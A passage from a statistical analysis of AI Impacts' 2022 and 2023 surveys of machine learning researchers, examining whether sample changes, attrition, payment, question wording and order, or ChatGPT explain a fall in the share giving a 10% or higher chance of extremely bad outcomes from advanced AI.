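The 58% is also an uncertain estimate of the original-venue share of respondents. It is 1,895 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, and 492 of those 3,270 answered nothing. Among those who did answer, the original-venue share could have been anywhere from 51% to 68%. At 51%, the other authors would need a mean of about 4%, with 28% of them answering 10% or more. That is possible, but they would be a strikingly unworried group. The two groups also overlap, since 529 of the 1,895 had published at one of the added venues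 as well.

The change of venues could still explain part of the fall. If authors from the added venues were ten percentage points less likely than NeurIPS and ICML authors to answer 10% or more, including them would lower the overall share by about four points. The gap would have to be about 13 points before chance could easily explain the rest of the fall. The share among the 2023 NeurIPS and ICML authors alone would show whether the change of venues mattered, but neither version of the paper includes it.

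### Researchers who left before the question

Attrition was much higher in 2022 than in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey in 2022, compared with 2,650 of 2,778 (95%) in 2023. The five-outcome question has 559 answers from 2022, so 179 respondents, nearly a quarter, are missing from it, compared with only 74 in 2023.

Most of the 179 people who didn't answer the five-outcome question probably never saw it. In 2023 it was the only question answered by everyone who saw it, probably because respondents could not continue without answering. Grace and colleagues also write that over 90% of those who saw each question answered it. If that was true in 2022, at most 621 people saw the five-outcome question, so at least 117 had left the survey before reaching it. If the question was also compulsory in 2022, all 179 had left before reaching it.

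Nobody knows what the missing people would have said, but we can calculate how much they could have changed the result. In 2022, about 268 of the 559 people who answered gave 10% or more. If none of the other 179 respondents would have done so, the share among all 738 would be 36%. If all of them would have, it would be 61%. The same calculation for 2023 gives a range of only 37% to 39%.

The next table has some cases in between. The last column uses the published 38% for 2023.

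| Share of the 179 missing people who would have answered 10% or more | Share among all 738 respondents in 2022 | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 2-point rise |
| 7% | 38% | none |
| 24% | 42% | 4-point fall |
| 48% (same as those who answered) | 48% | 10-point fall |
| 100% | 61% | 23-point fall |

Attrition alone could explain the whole fall only if no more than about 12 of the 179 missing people, or 7%, would have answered 10% or more, about a seventh of the rate among those who stayed. But a much smaller difference would still weaken the evidence. If the missing people were half as likely as the others to answer 10% or more, the fall would be about four points, roughly the margin of error.

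People who left the survey may have been less worried than those who stayed, since someone who thinks talk of extinction is silly might well abandon a survey about it. But people who left before reaching the five-outcome question cannot have left because of it. They may have been tired of the timing questions, which ask for three pairs of years and probabilities per milestone, and boredom has no obvious connection with views on risk. Anyone could use the public data to check whether the 2022 respondents who left early gave different timing forecasts from those who stayed.

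AI Impacts responds to the concern about attrition with a worst case for 2023, in which the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the direct question on extinction. The true medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th percentile for the five-outcome question and the 45th for the direct ones, and both are still 5%.

That reply does not hold for 2022. If all 179 missing people had been less worried than everyone who answered, the true median would be at about the 34th percentile of the published answers. A quarter of respondents answered 0%, so the median would still be above zero, but it could be below 5%.

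The 2023 respondent count also excludes the 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing. As a result, 97% of respondents answered the five-outcome question, but only 83% of those who opened the survey did. According to AI Impacts, these 492 people could see at most three pages of questions before they had to answer something, and only the third page mentioned human extinction.

Counting them makes attrition a weaker explanation of the fall. If everyone who left early in either year was half as likely as the others to answer 10% or more, the share giving such an answer would be about 42% in 2022 and 35% in 2023. The fall would then be seven or eight points, or somewhat less, since some people presumably also opened the 2022 survey and answered nothing.

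### Payment, logos and reputation

In 2023, AI Impacts offered $50 for a survey that it estimated took a median of 16 minutes. It mentions no payment in its account of the 2022 survey.

If the 2022 respondents were unpaid, payment could plausibly explain part of the fall. A researcher who worries about advanced AI may answer questions about it for free, while one with no interest in the subject needs another reason to respond. Payment would bring in more uninterested researchers, and the average answer would fall without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts paid people for a similar reason, to attract a broad group of respondents whose opinions were not their reason for taking part.

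The 2023 survey offered payment, but its overall response rate was no higher than in 2022. It was also open for a much shorter time and went to a wider range of researchers, so comparing the two years doesn't show how payment affected the response rate.

The 2023 pilot is a better test, because AI Impacts chose its paid and unpaid groups at random. Grace and colleagues do not report whether the two groups gave different answers on risk, but the groups were too small for a comparison to show much. With 150 respondents in each, as a 15% response rate would give, the margin of error on the difference in shares would be about 11 percentage points. AI Impacts also offered the unpaid group the reward a few days later, which made the two groups less different.

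The affiliations shown on the invitations may also have affected who responded. In 2022, Katja Grace sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Californian non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI). Writing for AI Impacts, she reports that the logos all drew responses from 8% to 9% of recipients before reminders. Some combinations of affiliations got more responses than others, but the pattern made sense to her only as noise. She says this was not a careful experiment.

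A logo associated with warnings about AI could attract some worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics, raising the average answer without changing the response rate. The 2023 invitations named Oxford, AI Impacts and the University of Bonn. If the 2022 logos had this effect, their absence in 2023 would have lowered the average.

The survey's growing fame probably worked in the opposite direction. More researchers in 2023 would have known that it asked about extinction, and those who cared about the subject had more reason to take part. AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, and a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. If fame raised the 2023 share, the fall would have been larger than ten points without it. AI Impacts doubts that recognition matters much, because the 2016 survey had the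 same 5% median when few people had heard of the organisation.

### Responders and non-responders

In both years, most of the people AI Impacts invited did not respond, so the calculation used for attrition gives a range too wide to be useful. In 2023, the 2,704 answers to the five-outcome question came from 15% of the working email addresses. The share of all invited researchers who would answer 10% or more could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on how the rest would have answered.

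The response rate was not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with over 20,000 invitations was about 10%. AI Impacts compares the survey with a more recent one of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, that had a 4% response rate. Even with a typical response rate, the results could be skewed if the people who answered think differently from those who didn't.

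Grace and colleagues looked for such differences in 2023 by taking random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. They used public information to make their best guess at each person's gender, region, number of citations, PhD start year, and whether the person worked in industry or academia. They found four notable differences:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among responders as among non-responders.
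- Women were 66% as common, though they were only about a tenth of either group.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.
- Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

On the five-outcome question, the median was 5% for respondents in both industry and academia, and for people who had studied in Asia, in North America and elsewhere. On the direct questions about extinction, the median was 10% for people who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in North America and Europe. AI Impacts points out that having too few respondents from Asia would therefore make the 2023 answers slightly too low. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But the sample has so few women that even a 20-point gap between women and men in the share answering 10% or more would change the overall share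 by less than a point.

Seniority matters a little more. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The figure was 59.0% among those with at least 1,000 citations and 48.0% among those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That holds for citations, but the ten-point gap for the longest-serving researchers is not negligible, and a 2023 sample with more of them would have had a lower overall share.

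All of these comparisons are from 2023. A bias that was equally strong in both years would not affect the change between them. If industry researchers were equally reluctant to respond in 2022, for example, their absence cannot explain why the share fell. Detecting a change in bias requires the same checks on the 2022 respondents, and Grace and colleagues describe only one such check.

### How many people stand behind the extinction figures

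In 2023, 95% of respondents answered one of the three direct questions about extinction, and those who answered the hundred-year question were a random subset. Some critics have objected that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. AI Impacts replies that these critics are treating the number who answered one version of a question as the number who answered any version.

The reply is right about 2023 but less persuasive for 2022. Only 42% of the 2022 respondents answered a direct question, and because of the attrition described above, they represent the people who got that far in the survey rather than everyone who started it. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the comparison between the two years than to the 2023 result.

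### Prior thought about advanced AI

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If people with a strong interest in the subject were more common in the 2022 sample, they could have raised that year's estimates of extinction risk.

Grace and colleagues report that 34% of the 621 people who had given the subject little or very little thought put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 71% of the 1,113 who had given it a lot or a great deal. These percentages conflict with the group's published 5% median and with the overall share.

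The two groups have 1,734 people in total, and the percentages imply that about 1,001 of them answered above 10%. In the whole sample, about 1,022 people answered 10% or more. That leaves only about 21 among the other 970 or so people who answered the five-outcome question, most of whom had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought. It is not believable that only 2% of them answered 10% or more when the figures are 34% for people who had thought less and 71% for people who had thought more.

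The matching figures for extremely good outcomes have the same problem. In the group that had thought more, 41% gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely good outcome, so the group's median cannot be above 10%, but the published median is 15%. No single correction seems to fix the table. Swapping the two groups would fix the figures for good outcomes but not those for bad ones. Reading the threshold for bad outcomes as "at least 5%" would match the overall figure of 58% at that level, but it would also require the median of those who had thought less to be below 5%, and the published median is 5%.

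Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the subject, an answer that AI Impacts illustrates with "This has been a particular interest of mine". Even if all of them answered 10% or more on the five-outcome question, about 31% of the other respondents must have done so too. So the most interested people cannot account for most of the 2023 respondents who answered 10% or more.

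Under the same extreme assumption, everyone in this group answered 10% or more in both years. If 31% of the others did too, the group would have to have made up about a quarter of the 2022 respondents to bring the share to 48% and so account for the fall. That is about two and a half times its proportion in 2023. Grace and colleagues do not give a separate figure for 2022, but the anonymised data might.

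On the direct questions, the median answer was 9% among people who had thought more about the subject and 5% among those who had thought less. AI Impacts uses the second figure to argue that enthusiasts didn't create the headline result, since someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to take a survey because of it. This argument works well for the 2023 median but less well for the share, which fell while the median stayed the same.

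### The matched panel

Asking the same people twice is the cleanest way to remove differences between samples. AI Impacts planned to do this in 2022 with a "matched panel", and contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

Neither the 2022 results page nor the 2025 journal article includes results from the panel. It would probably have been small. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2019 survey had 524, so at the 2022 response rate of 17%, about 60 and 90 of them, respectively, would have answered again, though people who have taken a survey once may be more willing to take it again.

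Even a full set of results from the panel would not help explain the fall between 2022 and 2023, because the panel was designed to compare 2016 and 2019 with 2022, and all of its answers date from before ChatGPT. The 2019 comparison is also weaker because Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI.

A panel for 2022 and 2023 would need people who answered in both years. Some must exist, because many researchers publish every year. If 30% of them crossed the 10% line between the two surveys, in either direction, a panel would need about 230 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a net fall of ten percentage points. That is two in five of the 559 who answered the five-outcome question in 2022. A panel that large is unlikely, because most of its members would have had to publish at one of the six venues again in 2022 and then respond to a second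 survey.

### The same respondents on the direct questions

One more check covers all of the explanations in this section. If the 2023 sample had fewer worried people because of the new venues, the $50 payment or lower attrition, its answers should have been lower on the direct questions too, since mostly the same people answered both kinds of question.

But the combined mean of the two repeated direct questions barely moved, while the five-outcome mean fell by about five points.

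The check is inconclusive. The 2023 survey could have drawn people who tend to be less worried about extinction at the same time as researchers in general became more worried, and the two changes could have cancelled out on the direct questions. The 2022 groups were also so small that a fall of two or three points, about what a modest change in the sample would produce, could have gone undetected. But if a change in the sample were large enough to explain the entire fall on the five-outcome question, there would have to be some reason it didn't affect the other two questions.

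The same reasoning applies to a real change of opinion. Researchers who had become much less worried about extinction should also have given lower answers when AI Impacts asked them about extinction directly.

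## Checking whether wording and question order could explain the change

A question's wording can push answers up or down, but if the effect is the same in two surveys, it doesn't distort the change between them. AI Impacts repeated three risk questions from 2022 word for word in 2023, so wording alone is a poor explanation for the ten-point fall on the five-outcome question. But AI Impacts also rearranged the questionnaire and added new questions, and half of the 2023 respondents saw one of the new questions before the five-outcome question.

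The standard errors and margins of error below are own arithmetic, and the margins are at the 95% level.

### How the format of a question affects its answers

The answers to the five-outcome question must add up to 100, so the number for the last outcome, "extremely bad", depends partly on the other four. A researcher who first answers 10, 40, 30, 10 and 10 might later expect more ordinary benefits from AI and raise "on balance good" from 40 to 45. The extra five points must come from the other outcomes, and some may come from "extremely bad" even if the researcher hasn't thought about extinction since. The direct questions ask for a single number, so changing the answer doesn't require changing any others.

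The last box also mentions extinction only as an example. Grace and colleagues noticed that the answers for this box were close to the answers to the direct questions, and suggested that most of the "extremely bad" futures people imagined involved extinction or lasting disempowerment. AI Impacts is more doubtful in its FAQ. Some respondents wrote comments about other risks, and the word "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does. A respondent who reads the example as a definition might put permanent disempowerment under "on balance bad".

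The mean answer to the five-outcome question was about two points below that for the general extinction question in 2022, and seven points below it in 2023. Perhaps respondents expect disaster from AI less capable than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or sort outcomes into the five categories differently, or give the last category less probability because they must also assign some to the other four. Any of these could produce a gap, but none alone explains why the gap grew while the wording stayed the same.

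### The narrower question with the higher answer

In both surveys, the median answer was higher for the loss-of-control question than for the general extinction question, even though the general question also covers extinction caused by loss of control.

In 2022, AI Impacts offered noise and the representativeness heuristic as explanations. People using this heuristic judge how likely something is by how well it matches their picture of it. A flood caused by a burst dam can't be more likely than a flood from any cause, but people may rate it higher because it is easier to imagine. Humans losing control of their machines is likewise the familiar story about dangerous AI.

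In 2022, the two groups' means differed by 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.7, so the gap could reasonably be attributed to noise. The 2023 groups were much larger, and their means still differed by 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Combining the two years gives a gap of about 3.5 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly twice in a thousand tries, so the wording itself probably raises the answers.

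That makes the representativeness heuristic the better of the two explanations, though neither survey tested it directly. Respondents may also have misread the question, which asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" or similar disempowerment. A hurried reader could assume the inability and estimate only how likely extinction would then be. That conditional probability can be higher than the overall one without any error in reasoning.

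When comparing the two years, the size of this effect matters more than its cause. The loss-of-control wording raised the mean by 4.8 points in 2022 and 3.2 in 2023. The difference of 1.6 points has a standard error of 3.0, so there is no sign that the effect changed.

### What the 2023 random assignment shows

In 2023, Grace and colleagues assigned the three direct questions at random, partly as an experiment to learn how much wording matters. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 51% on the loss-of-control question, 47% on the general question and 41% on the hundred-year question.

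The ten-point gap between the loss-of-control and hundred-year questions has a margin of error of about five points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The six-point gap between the general and hundred-year questions is only slightly larger than its margin of error. The four-point gap between the general and loss-of-control questions could by itself be due to chance, and the evidence for a real difference between those two comes from the means.

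A 100-year limit should lower the answers, so these differences are not purely framing effects. Strangely, the loss-of-control question is also narrower than the general one, yet it got higher answers.

A few added words can therefore move the share by as much as it fell between the two surveys. If the wording of the five-outcome question had changed in 2023, the new wording could plausibly have explained the drop.

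Framing effects were larger still on the timing questions. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years matching fixed probabilities, and the other half for the probabilities matching fixed years. In 2023 the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Both figures were shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift towards earlier dates was too large for this framing effect to explain. The same check isn't possible for the risk questions, because the five-outcome question has had only one version.

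### Example odds and very small probabilities

None of the risk questions gives respondents any rare events to compare with, and such comparisons can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute report by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how they were asked. The low estimates came from people who had seen example odds of unlikely events.

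According to AI Impacts, the examples included the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and the people who saw them also had to answer in the form "1 in X". The result therefore doesn't show how much the examples and the answer format each contributed.

Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might affect AI researchers, but they expect expertise and training in quantitative work to make it smaller. AI Impacts gives more detailed reasons for doubt:

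- A person whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. It is hard to see how they would arrive at 5.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or other high figures. If 5% secretly means something tiny, those answers need a similar explanation.
- As far as AI Impacts knows, only one study has found the effect, and nobody has shown that answers given after seeing the examples are more reliable.
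- If comparison with rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about the subject should give low figures, since they have had time to make such comparisons. They give similar or somewhat higher ones.

The argument about whole numbers is evidence against people mistyping tiny probabilities. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that people have no firm estimate and build one from whatever the question supplies. Such a person could sincerely answer 5% to one version and 1 in a million to another. The argument from prior thought is also weak, because worried people may think about the subject more, as Grace and colleagues say about a related result. The timing forecasts show that quantitative training doesn't generally protect researchers from framing effects. The same population gave answers 17 years apart depending on whether AI Impacts supplied the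 year and asked for a probability, or the reverse.

Neither survey showed respondents example odds, so their absence can't explain the difference between the years. It does make the fall harder to interpret, because a bias cancels out between years only if it adds or subtracts the same amount each time. If example odds had cut everyone's answers to a thousandth of their size, hardly anyone would have given 10% or more in either year, and the ten-point fall in the share who did would have disappeared. The answers to this question did change, but how large a change in belief that represents depends on how far one trusts people's use of percentages.

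### The dispute over loaded questions

Some critics say the questions make extinction seem more likely. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 survey and declined to take it, saying that, as in earlier years, many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen, what the AI could do or when.

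Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She said at least one survey should ask, though not to the exclusion of everything else. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

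Grace defends asking the question, while Dietterich's complaint is about what the answers mean. The results offer some evidence on that complaint. The five-outcome question lists two good outcomes, two bad ones and a neutral one, while the direct questions mention only catastrophe. If one-sided wording inflates the answers, the direct questions should get higher ones. They did by a wide margin in 2023, but in 2022 the two means were within two percentage points of each other, so the evidence for inflation comes mostly from one year.

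Van Erven's complaint has less support. In the one available comparison, respondents gave higher answers to the loss-of-control question, which names a broad cause, than to the question that names none. A more detailed scenario might still have lowered their answers.

AI Impacts' point about everyday risks applies only to 2023, because the questions it refers to were new that year. If Dietterich is right that a focus on extinction inflates the answers, the 2022 answers would have been more inflated, and some of the fall could come from the more balanced 2023 questionnaire.

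Loaded wording could also create a change if, after a year of public argument about AI and extinction, more respondents resented the question and answered low in protest. As a rough check, AI Impacts asked in both years how far people's concerns about AI risk were due to misunderstandings of AI research. A backlash should have raised the share answering "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", but Grace and colleagues report that it was 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023.

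### Whether the shared questions changed

AI Impacts' results pages for 2022 and 2023 show identical wording for the general extinction and loss-of-control questions. For the five-outcome question, the 2023 instruction, which Grace and colleagues print in a footnote, differs from the one AI Impacts published in 2022 only in ending with a full stop instead of a colon. The five boxes have the same labels.

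The five-outcome question also depends on the definition of HLMI. The questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) exported from its survey software on 3 August 2022, the day the survey closed, gives that definition right after the consent text. AI Impacts quotes the same sentences for 2023. The journal article's wording differs slightly at the start ("is achieved when" instead of "say we have"), but this looks like a paraphrase.

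The mix of timing questions also changed little. Some respondents forecast HLMI, and others forecast the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The second group gives far later dates, so a different mix might have changed respondents' frame of mind for later questions. About 70% of respondents with usable answers were in the HLMI group in 2022 and 69% in 2023 (own arithmetic from counts in Grace and colleagues).

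### What AI Impacts added in 2023

AI Impacts calls the two questionnaires nearly identical, but it lists new questions and "some changes to the order and flow" among the notable differences. A question can affect later answers by bringing certain ideas to mind. The next table lists the main additions and the direction each might push answers about extinction. These directions are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

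| New in 2023 | Answers | Possible push on later risk answers |
|---|---|---|
| How much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserves over the next 30 years | 1,345 | Up, by bringing dangers to mind, or down, by drawing attention to milder harms |
| How likely some leading AI systems are to have each of eleven traits by 2043 | 649 to 667 | Up, since one trait is taking actions to attain power |
| Whether AI systems in 2028 will be able to explain their decisions truthfully | 912 | Slightly up, since 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
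| Which pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future | 675 | Unclear, perhaps down because it asks about optimism |
| Seven extra milestones, such as fine-tuning a language model without human help | About 250 each | Unclear |
| The hundred-year question | 655 | None, since nobody who got it also got another direct question |

The scenarios are the most important addition because AI Impacts reports where they appeared in the 2023 survey. Half of the respondents had rated them before extinction first came up, on the third page. The direct question came at the end, after any other new questions a respondent received.

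Rating the scenarios first could have raised or lowered the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" in the five-outcome question. Most of the scenarios fall well short of extinction, including the two that concerned respondents most, false information such as deepfakes and the manipulation of public opinion. A respondent who had just rated these might think of bad outcomes as things like deepfakes and put less probability on "extremely bad". But the list also includes dangerous groups using AI to make engineered viruses and a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe, which could easily have the opposite effect.

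Between the surveys, the mean probability for "on balance bad" rose by only one point, while the means for "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" rose by three points each. If a list of harms had led respondents to think of milder harms instead of extinction, the probability would most likely have moved to "on balance bad", so such a list doesn't seem to explain this pattern.

The scenarios would also have needed a large effect, because only half of the respondents saw them first. To explain the whole ten-point fall, they would have had to lower the share in that half by about 20 points, from 48% to 28%. Lowering it by about 11 points (own arithmetic) would leave a fall that chance could easily explain, but even that is slightly more than the largest gap between the three direct questions. If the other half saw another new question at that stage, and it lowered their answers too, a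 smaller effect across all respondents would be enough.

The new questions in 2023 could also have hidden a real fall in concern about extinction. The direct questions came last that year, after whatever scenarios, traits or other new questions a respondent had seen. If these made respondents more worried, they would have raised the answers to the direct questions. The combined mean of the two repeated direct questions barely changed, but that could reflect a small fall in concern offset by a small rise from the new questions.

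AI Impacts did properly test one of the additions. Its question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research included a list of examples, and in 2023 half of the respondents got an extra example about bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the halves (p = 0.56, from 1,329 answers). This is reassuring about small edits, but it provides little evidence about the effect of showing a whole page of scenarios before a question that asks for probabilities.

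### The position of the five-outcome question

The exported 2022 questionnaire doesn't record the order in which people saw the questions because, according to AI Impacts, the export loses the page breaks and survey flow. The dropout figures give some evidence about the order. Assuming everyone who finished the survey answered the five-outcome question, nearly nine in ten of those who left the 2022 survey early did so before answering it, compared with fewer than six in ten in 2023 (own arithmetic).

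One explanation is that the five-outcome question came later in the 2022 survey, so respondents had more chances to quit before reaching it. Another is that the 2022 respondents found the timing questions more tiresome. Some who finished may also have skipped the five-outcome question, if the 2022 survey allowed it.

Placing the five-outcome question later in the 2022 survey could have raised the answers. Both surveys included computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, which ends with the warning that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Researchers who read it before dividing up the 100% might well have put more into the last box. If AI Impacts then moved the question to the third page in 2023, ahead of Russell's argument, the answers could have fallen even though no researcher had changed their mind.

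Of the possible order effects, this one fits the results best. It would lower answers to the five-outcome question but not to the direct questions, provided that the direct questions came late in both years. A less worried sample or a general loss of concern should have lowered both. But order alone would have to lower answers by about ten points on average, and the evidence that the five-outcome question moved at all is a pattern in the dropout figures.

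Grace and colleagues describe several randomised tests of wording but none of question order. The 2023 data still allow an unplanned test of order, because AI Impacts assigned questions at random at each stage. Anyone with the anonymised answers could compare the five-outcome results of people who rated the scenarios first with those of everyone else. With about 1,350 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in shares would be under four points, small enough to show whether the scenarios had the 20-point effect needed to explain the change. If AI Impacts also moved the five-outcome question itself, this comparison couldn't measure the effect of that move. Measuring it would have required giving some of the 2023 respondents the survey in its 2022 order.

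## Judging whether ChatGPT explains the change

ChatGPT is the obvious candidate to explain the change, because OpenAI released it between the two surveys and few machine learning researchers can have ignored it. The answers may have fallen because researchers saw language models follow instructions and became less afraid that people would lose control of advanced AI. Alternatively, events in 2023 may have both reassured and alarmed them, with the two effects partly cancelling out.

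Neither survey asked respondents why their views had changed. The only available test is to work out which other answers should have changed under each explanation, then check whether they did. The standard errors, pooled figures and worked examples below are this report's own calculations.

### What researchers might have found reassuring

Before ChatGPT, many researchers took seriously the argument that a capable machine would cause disaster by following its instructions too literally. In Stuart Russell's version, a system that maximises an objective will often set anything the objective leaves out to an extreme value. When AI Impacts put this argument to respondents in 2022, 58% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Only 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

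ChatGPT's users ask for things in ordinary language, leave out most of what they mean, and usually get something sensible. A researcher who had pictured a machine that took requests literally, like that genie, could reasonably have put less probability on disaster after using ChatGPT.

A chatbot that follows requests is weak evidence about the kind of system Russell's argument describes, which is far more capable, acts on its own, and has reasons to resist being switched off. ChatGPT also surprised the surveyed researchers less than it surprised the public. OpenAI had described InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, months before the 2022 survey opened.

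If the answers fell because researchers felt reassured about control, answers to the loss-of-control question should have fallen at least as much as answers to the five-outcome question. More researchers should also have dismissed public concern as misunderstanding, and support for more safety research should have weakened or at least stopped growing.

The rival explanation is harder to test. Researchers who found ChatGPT well behaved also saw how quickly GPT-4 followed it and read open letters signed by prominent colleagues. If these influences pushed in opposite directions, the average answer could have stayed about the same. If some researchers had become calmer and others more worried, the answers should also have spread out, but the standard deviations for the two direct questions hardly changed. Each researcher may instead have felt both effects and ended up roughly where they started.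 That would explain the answers to the direct questions, but not why the five-outcome answers fell.

### Why the direct questions count against reassurance

The mean on the five-outcome question fell by about a third. The same proportional fall on the loss-of-control question would have taken its mean from 20.5% to under 14%. The 2023 mean was 19.4%, and the 95% interval for the change excludes a fall that large. This is the strongest evidence against the reassurance hypothesis, because loss of control is the danger that a well-behaved language model might make less frightening.

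The mean answer to the general extinction question rose by half a percentage point. That question also covers disasters that people cause deliberately with AI, so reassurance about controlling AI should have affected it less.

Researchers may have come to think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) less dangerous but more likely to arrive. This would reconcile the results, because only the five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist. Suppose that in 2022 they gave HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing and, if it did, a 14% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The overall risk would be 8.4%. In 2023, a 93% chance of HLMI and a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome would also give 8.4%.

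The published means rule out the simple form of this reconciliation. Multiplying 9% by any probability gives at most 9%, but the 2023 mean on the general extinction question was 16.2%. At least seven points must come from something else, such as disasters caused by AI that falls short of HLMI, or the difference in format between the two questions. If either is large enough to account for those points, the change in the chance of HLMI is no longer needed to explain why answers to the two questions diverged.

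### Earlier dates for human-level machines

Researchers' forecasts of when AI would reach major milestones moved earlier between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues report that the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the previous six years it had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. The year for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027, and the year for a 50% chance of full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

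The forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. The largest changes were in forecasts for distant and very general abilities, where a striking demonstration may have the most influence.

These dates are good evidence that the year's events affected researchers, and ChatGPT is a natural explanation. But they are poor evidence about how researchers saw the risk, because someone who expects HLMI sooner may think it either safer or more dangerous. For example, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI much sooner than the others, but their median answer to the five-outcome question was no higher.

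Researchers' expectations of what would happen after HLMI hardly changed. AI Impacts asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do nearly all research and so speed up their own improvement. In both years, the median respondent thought the argument for it had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimates in both surveys were a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. If ChatGPT changed researchers' views of HLMI, it affected their predictions of when it would arrive far more than their predictions of its consequences.

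### Support for safety research and the misunderstanding question

Among 2022 respondents, 68% thought society should prioritise AI safety research more or much more than it did. In 2023, 70% did. With 1,329 answers in 2023 and at most 738 in 2022, the standard error of the change is at least two points, so this is no detectable change in either direction. (AI Impacts' own 2022 page gives 69%, probably because of rounding.)

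Under the reassurance hypothesis, support for prioritising safety research more should have fallen, but the question is an imprecise measure of concern about extinction. AI Impacts defines safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI, and its examples include making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on the public benefits of AI. Someone who stopped worrying about extinction could still want more of this work. Respondents also had to judge the priority "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". If they thought society was already giving safety more attention in 2023, fewer would have supported a further increase at the same level of concern. The steady figure could therefore hide some rise in concern.

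The share of researchers who attributed concerns about AI risk largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research fell from 59% to 55%. If researchers had been reassured, the share should have risen. But the fall is at most about two standard errors, and less if, like many questions, this one went to only some of the respondents. Respondents might also have had different concerns in mind by October 2023, thinking of chatbots and fake news rather than machines escaping human control.

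Neither result supports the reassurance explanation or is strong enough to refute it, but they make it hard to argue that researchers had generally become more dismissive of AI risk.

### Whether 2022 was the unusual year

The answers may also have fallen from 2022 to 2023 because the 2022 answers were unusually high. In that case, the 2023 answers were a return to normal, and the fall could have happened without any event in between causing it.

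There is some evidence for this in the 2016 survey. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but AI Impacts found that the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%, or from about ten people to about fifty. If all 352 people in the 2016 survey answered the question, the rise is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. New venues can't explain it either, since both surveys invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors.

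This increase happened entirely before ChatGPT. If the extra six people in every hundred would otherwise have answered 10%, their answers of 50% or more raised the mean by at least 2.4 points, about half of the five points it then lost between 2022 and 2023. On this reading, part of the apparent reassurance after ChatGPT reflects the changing share of very worried respondents, who were rare in 2016, common in 2022, and perhaps rarer again in 2023.

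The next table sets the 2016 and 2022 results beside those of the two later surveys. The 2024 figures are from Portfolio.

| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome question: median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% | not in press reports |
| Five-outcome question: share at 50% or more | 3% | 9% | no figure printed | not in press reports |
| General extinction question: median | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
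| General extinction question: mean | not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Want safety research prioritised more | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% date for full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

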